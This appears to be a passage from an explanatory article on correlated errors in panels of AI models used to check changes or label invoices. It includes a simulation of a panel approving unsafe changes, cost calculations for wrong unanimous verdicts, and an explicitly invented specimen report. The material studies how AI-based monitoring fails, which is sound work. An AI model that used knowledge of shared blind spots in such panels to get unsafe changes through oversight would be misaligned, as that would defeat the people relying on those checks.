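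In a simulation of different levels of correlation, based on the panel's results on invented scenarios, the panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0, 0.8% at 0.5 and 8.4% at 1.

However, the presumption of dependence applies only to models from the same family. For different families without data, He and Yu say only that the correlation may remain above zero, although several studies have found that models from different companies share nearly as many errors. He and Yu also estimated correlations from only 90 scenarios with clear right answers, about 30 in each of three technical areas. A model that errs on 10% of the scenarios in one area makes about three mistakes, too few to show whether another model tends to make the same ones.

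Reporting a range shows whether more measurement would be worthwhile. Let c again be the probability that the three models are all right or all wrong together, and suppose an audit puts it between 0.2 and 0.6. A unanimous verdict is wrong between 2.7% and 6.8% of the time. If a wrong answer costs $2,000, the expected loss is between $53 and $135, so the operator should check every verdict without measuring c more precisely. If it costs $200, the expected loss is between about $5 and $14, and a larger audit could change the decision. Without any audit, the range may be too wide to help, and a cautious operator will assume the worst value in it.

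All these policies still rely on the models' error rates. If the models err more often on live items than the operator believes, even assuming that their errors are completely dependent is too optimistic.

### A specimen report

The invented report below contains what a reader needs to judge whether three models are independent. It gives the number of items with each pattern of error, because Bhardwaj and colleagues found that phi alone can mislead when error rates differ. It also separates bad invoices that the models passed from good ones they rejected. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* made a similar distinction between features that all four models wrongly attributed to a writing system and features they all missed.

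| Entry | Figures and conditions |
|---|---|
| Task | Labelling one company's supplier invoices "valid" or "invalid" |
| Models | A, B and C, from three companies; exact versions, prompts and tools attached |
| Sample | 1,000 invoices, drawn at random from all 100,000 received in September 2026, whatever the verdicts; no planted items |
| Contact | None; the company stored all three outputs before comparing them |
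| Right answers | From an accountant who had not seen the verdicts; a second accountant found no mistakes in a random 200, so up to about 1.5% could be wrong |
| Errors by each model | A 50, B 52, C 54 |
| Patterns of error | None wrong 891; only A 22, only B 25, only C 30; A and B 8, A and C 5, B and C 4; all three 15 |
| All three wrong | 1.5% (95% interval 0.8% to 2.5%); 0.014% expected if independent |
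| Unanimous verdicts that were wrong | 15 of 906, or 1.7% (95% interval 0.9% to 2.7%) |
| Phi | A and B 0.42, A and C 0.35, B and C 0.32, each with a margin of about 0.12; 1.7 effective votes |
| Direction of the 15 shared errors | 12 bad invoices passed, 3 good invoices rejected |
| Shared errors by kind of invoice | Established suppliers 3 of 800; new suppliers 12 of 200 |
| Valid until | Any change to a model, prompt or tool, or to the mix of suppliers; three months at most |
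| Not covered | Other documents, other companies, new methods of fraud |

These models clearly don't err independently. They were all wrong on the same 15 invoices, while independent models would all be wrong on about 0.1 on average. The panel is still useful, because its majority was wrong on 32 invoices, compared with 50 for its best single model. The entry on right answers is the weakest, because the first accountant may have overlooked some bad invoices. If that happened at the highest rate the second accountant's check allows, and every model passed those invoices, there would be about 30 shared errors instead of 15.
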